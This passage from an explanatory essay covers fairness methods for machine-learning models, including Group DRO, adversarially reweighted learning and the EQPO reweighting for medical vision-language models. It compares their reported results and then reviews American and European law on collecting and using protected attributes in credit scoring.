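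A check by Zhao and colleagues makes their result on Adult harder to interpret. When they picked the "related" features at random, the demographic parity gap fell to 5.7 points, lower than with the features chosen by experts. Knowledge of which features are related to gender can't explain that drop. Part of the explanation may be that training can reduce a covariance by pulling everyone's score towards the average, which narrows a gap in average scores without changing the ranking. On COMPAS, the expert choice did help, since random features left an equal opportunity gap of 22.6 points.

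### Protecting whoever the model serves worst

Max-min fairness tries to make the worst-off group's error as low as possible rather than to equalize error across groups. Suppose one model makes errors on 10% of a group of 800 people and 30% of a group of 200, or 14% overall. A second model makes errors on 16% and 20%, or 16.8% overall. The first model has the lower overall error, which ordinary training minimizes, but the second is better under max-min fairness because its highest group error is 20% rather than 30%.

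Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) requires group labels during training. After each batch of training examples, it multiplies each group's weight by a number that grows with the group's error, so training concentrates on whichever group has the highest error. Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) doesn't need group labels. It trains a second network to find regions of the data where the main network makes many mistakes and to give the people in those regions more weight.

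In tests by Zhao and colleagues, ARL had the highest accuracy on Adult, 86.1%, and reduced the equal opportunity gap there from 4.6 points to 3.4. But it widened the demographic parity gap from 8.9 points to 14.1 on Adult and from 17.1 to 28.6 on COMPAS. They point out that ARL was designed for a different kind of fairness, so the wider gaps are not exactly a failure.

Label bias is a bigger worry because max-min training treats the labels as correct. If a lender's staff wrongly recorded some women as defaulters, a model that predicts these women will repay is scored as wrong, and ARL will push it to reproduce the staff's errors. The people ARL finds may also have nothing in common except poor data.

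### EQPO: rewards scaled by group

*EQPO*, first posted in October 2025, applies this kind of weighting to language models that read medical images, write out their reasoning and give a diagnosis. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method in which the "group" is a set of answers to one question, not a group of people.

For each image, the model writes ten answers. A right diagnosis earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage:

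advantage = (reward − average reward for this image) / standard deviation of those rewards

If two of the ten answers are right, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right answer has an advantage of 2 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable. It also limits how much one update can gain from changing an answer's probability. If all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that image.

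EQPO divides each advantage by two "temperatures", one for the dataset and one for the patient's demographic group within it:

temperature = √(number of patients) × average reward

Suppose a batch contains 400 patients from a majority group, with an average reward of 0.8, and 25 from a minority group, with an average of 0.5. The groups' temperatures are 20 × 0.8 = 16 and 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so an answer about a minority patient counts 6.4 times as much as one about a majority patient. This raises the minority's share of the total weight from 6% to 29%. EQPO then rescales the whole batch to keep the overall size of the update about the same.

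These weights change with the model's performance, unlike the fixed rewards in the British COVID-19 studies. If a small group already gets good diagnoses, its average reward is high and its weight falls. The square root is a compromise, because dividing by the full number of patients gave a smaller gap in true positive rates but made training unstable and lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are right.

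*EQPO* uses this scaling partly because GRPO gives no learning signal for hard minority cases on which every answer is wrong. The scaling does not solve that problem, because the advantages in those cases are zero and stay zero when divided by any temperature.

### EQPO without demographic labels

When patients' groups are unknown, EQPO sorts patients by how the model performs on them. It lists each patient's ten rewards and uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to put patients with similar lists together. EQPO then treats the clusters as groups, so a small cluster of difficult cases gets a high weight.

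The lists are an odd basis for clustering, because the order of the answers is arbitrary. If the model gets the first five answers right for one patient and the last five right for another, the two cases are equally difficult, yet their lists differ in all ten places. Each list differs in only five places from that of a patient for whom every answer is wrong. Clustering on the average reward would avoid this problem.

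The clusters partly match age and sex. In a mammography dataset, patients over 75 made up 33% of one cluster and 3% of the other. But across the datasets, the adjusted Rand index was only 0.109, where 0 is a random match and 1 is a perfect one. *EQPO* acknowledges that the clusters could instead reflect the scanner or the hospital.

A comparison with random clusters suggests that demographics may not matter much here. The F1 gap between groups was 9.2 points out of 100 with no clusters, 8.1 with random clusters and 7.2 with reward-based clusters. Random clusters therefore achieved more than half of the improvement, even though they don't identify real groups.

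### How EQPO did against ordinary training and Group DRO

The experiments used seven public datasets with about 280,000 records, including X-rays, CT scans, mammograms, ultrasound and photographs of skin. They grouped patients by sex and by age band. The table shows averages over four runs for two of the three models tested. Each gap is the difference between the best and worst groups, and the false discovery gap is the difference in the share of positive diagnoses that are wrong.

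| Model and training | True positive gap | False positive gap | False discovery gap | F1 gap | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QoQ-Med3, GRPO | 10.4 | 8.5 | 16.6 | 9.2 | 76.6% | 30.1 |
| QoQ-Med3, GRPO with Group DRO | 7.0 | 6.1 | 25.2 | 9.6 | 77.4% | 27.6 |
| QoQ-Med3, EQPO | 5.5 | 5.2 | 22.7 | 5.3 | 78.7% | 30.2 |
| QoQ-Med3, EQPO without labels | 5.7 | 5.8 | 30.6 | 7.2 | 79.2% | 29.4 |
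| MedGemma, GRPO | 6.5 | 4.8 | 22.4 | 8.0 | 80.0% | 31.2 |
| MedGemma, GRPO with Group DRO | 7.4 | 5.0 | 16.0 | 8.7 | 81.2% | 32.7 |
| MedGemma, EQPO | 6.7 | 5.3 | 11.7 | 7.2 | 81.8% | 32.2 |
| MedGemma, EQPO without labels | 11.6 | 5.7 | 25.2 | 10.7 | 79.2% | 35.1 |

On QoQ-Med3, EQPO with group labels beat Group DRO on every measure in the table. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it nearly halved the gaps in true positive rate and F1, although the false discovery gap grew. Qwen-2.5-VL showed the same pattern. On MedGemma, the gaps in true and false positive rates were slightly larger than with GRPO, and the clearest gain was in false discoveries.

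The version without labels is less convincing. On MedGemma it did worse than ordinary GRPO on five of seven fairness measures, and the gap in true positive rates rose from 6.5 to 11.6 points. The *EQPO* abstract reports a 27.2% smaller false discovery gap on MedGemma "while raising F1 by 12.5%" without labels. The first figure compares the labelled version with Group DRO and the second compares the unlabelled version with GRPO, so no single model achieved both.

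Some of these gaps were measured on few patients. Chest X-rays are by far the largest dataset in training, but their test set has only 225 records, and the table has no margins of error. Some groups also did worse than with GRPO. In one skin dataset, MedGemma's F1 was 21% lower for patients aged 18 to 25 and 29% lower for those aged 26 to 50, but 39% higher for those aged 51 to 75.

A hospital that has demographic labels for some of its patients would therefore do better to use them than to rely on clusters. A hospital with no labels cannot tell whether the unlabelled version has narrowed the gaps between groups, as it did on QoQ-Med3, or widened them, as it did on MedGemma.

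### American law on collecting and using the attribute

American credit law restricts both collecting group labels and using them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is mortgages, for which lenders must request race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor lenders. A lender may also ask in order to run a self-test, which is a check on its own compliance that meets the regulation's conditions.

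Small-business loans are due to become another exception. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has a final rule on data about these loans that took effect on June 30, 2026, but lenders don't have to comply until January 1, 2028.

The ban on using protected attributes in loan decisions has a partial exception for age. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as long as it doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. Special purpose credit programmes, which lend to people whom ordinary lending fails to reach, were another exception and could require applicants to belong to a particular group. Venable explains that for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics in this way.

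That restriction came in the same rule that ended disparate-impact liability, which Regulation B had included since 1977 under the name "effects test". In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits over the rule. The CFPB proposed the rule that November. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The final text, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), appeared on April 22 and took effect on July 21.

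According to KPMG (2026), the bureau reasons that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic, and that these words do not refer to the effects of an action. If a lender's model reconstructs race from other features without anyone intending it, the resulting gap between racial groups is no longer illegal in itself under the federal credit regulation. A lender that chooses a proxy on purpose is still discriminating directly.

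Opponents are challenging the rule in court. On May 27, the National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI sued in Washington, arguing that the bureau had exceeded its authority, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. BLDS and SolasAI help lenders test for discrimination, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. In the October suit that Rouzer describes, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations are suing in a federal court in Massachusetts. They also challenge the new limits on special purpose programmes and on the ban against discouraging applicants.

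The rule covers only one law. The Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute, so an executive order can stop federal agencies from bringing such cases but can't stop workers from suing.

States can go further, as Massachusetts did in its settlement with Earnest. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that fourteen attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and state officials have said that its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule on September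 3, 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the association argues the surest way for a lender to avoid liability is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on the claim when Romero wrote.

### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation bans processing data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. The ban does not cover sex or age, so a European lender can usually record them under the regulation's ordinary rules for personal data.

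Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals and software for screening job applicants. Providers of these systems may process the sensitive categories where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must also secure the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

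In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus on AI, which would move this permission to a new Article 4a and extend it, with safeguards, to other AI systems and to the companies that use them. The proposal would also postpone the duties for high-risk systems. A bank that buys its scoring model from another company therefore needs to check which version is in force, because the 2024 text gives the permission only to the provider.

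The AI Act doesn't make it lawful to use the data in a decision. Other EU laws forbid direct and indirect discrimination, but the characteristics they cover depend on whether the case concerns work, goods or services. A practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage must have a legitimate aim and use appropriate and necessary means. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different prices when statistics supported the difference.

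### Using the attribute in training but not in decisions

Corrections that use S only in training, such as reweighting, fit the European deletion rule much better than those that use S in every decision, such as separate thresholds. This is because a lender can't delete data it needs for the next applicant. Since 1991, American employment law has also explicitly forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

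Training with S can be defended as lawful because the finished model has no input for race, so two applicants with identical records get identical scores. Designers also always choose among many possible models, and checking which of them treats groups more equally takes nothing away from a particular applicant.

Opponents answer that the designer still chose the model's weights because of race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had discriminated by throwing out firefighters' exam results because of the racial pattern in them. An employer may discard results for that reason only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. If courts reason the same way about credit, the 2026 rule has weakened the position of lenders that correct their models, because outside housing they can no longer cite disparate-impact liability under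 federal credit law to justify the correction.

Defenders can distinguish the two situations because the firefighters had already studied for and taken the exam, while nobody has a claim to a model that a lender has not yet used. This seems a good reason to treat training differently, but it is weaker when a lender retrains a model already in use and existing customers end up worse off. It also doesn't settle whether a statute that forbids lenders from considering race applies to how they design a model.

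Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley object, more on grounds of fairness than of law, that a model without access to S at the time of the decision can help a group only by favouring features that are common in it. To help B, the loyalty-card lender would have to favour people without a card. That would help 800 members of B but also 200 members of A, and it would do nothing for the 200 members of B who have a card. Separate thresholds would reach the intended people more accurately, but they are the method the law is most likely to forbid.

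A bank that stores its customers' ethnicity could leak or misuse the data, and some customers will reasonably refuse to provide it. Estimating race from surnames removes the need to ask, but it still raises a privacy problem because the bank holds a guess that the customer never saw and cannot correct. A separate team could hold the data for a sample of customers and report only the gaps between groups, which would be enough for an audit. Training a correction usually takes more records than that, and the model's designers would need access to those records or to weights calculated from them.
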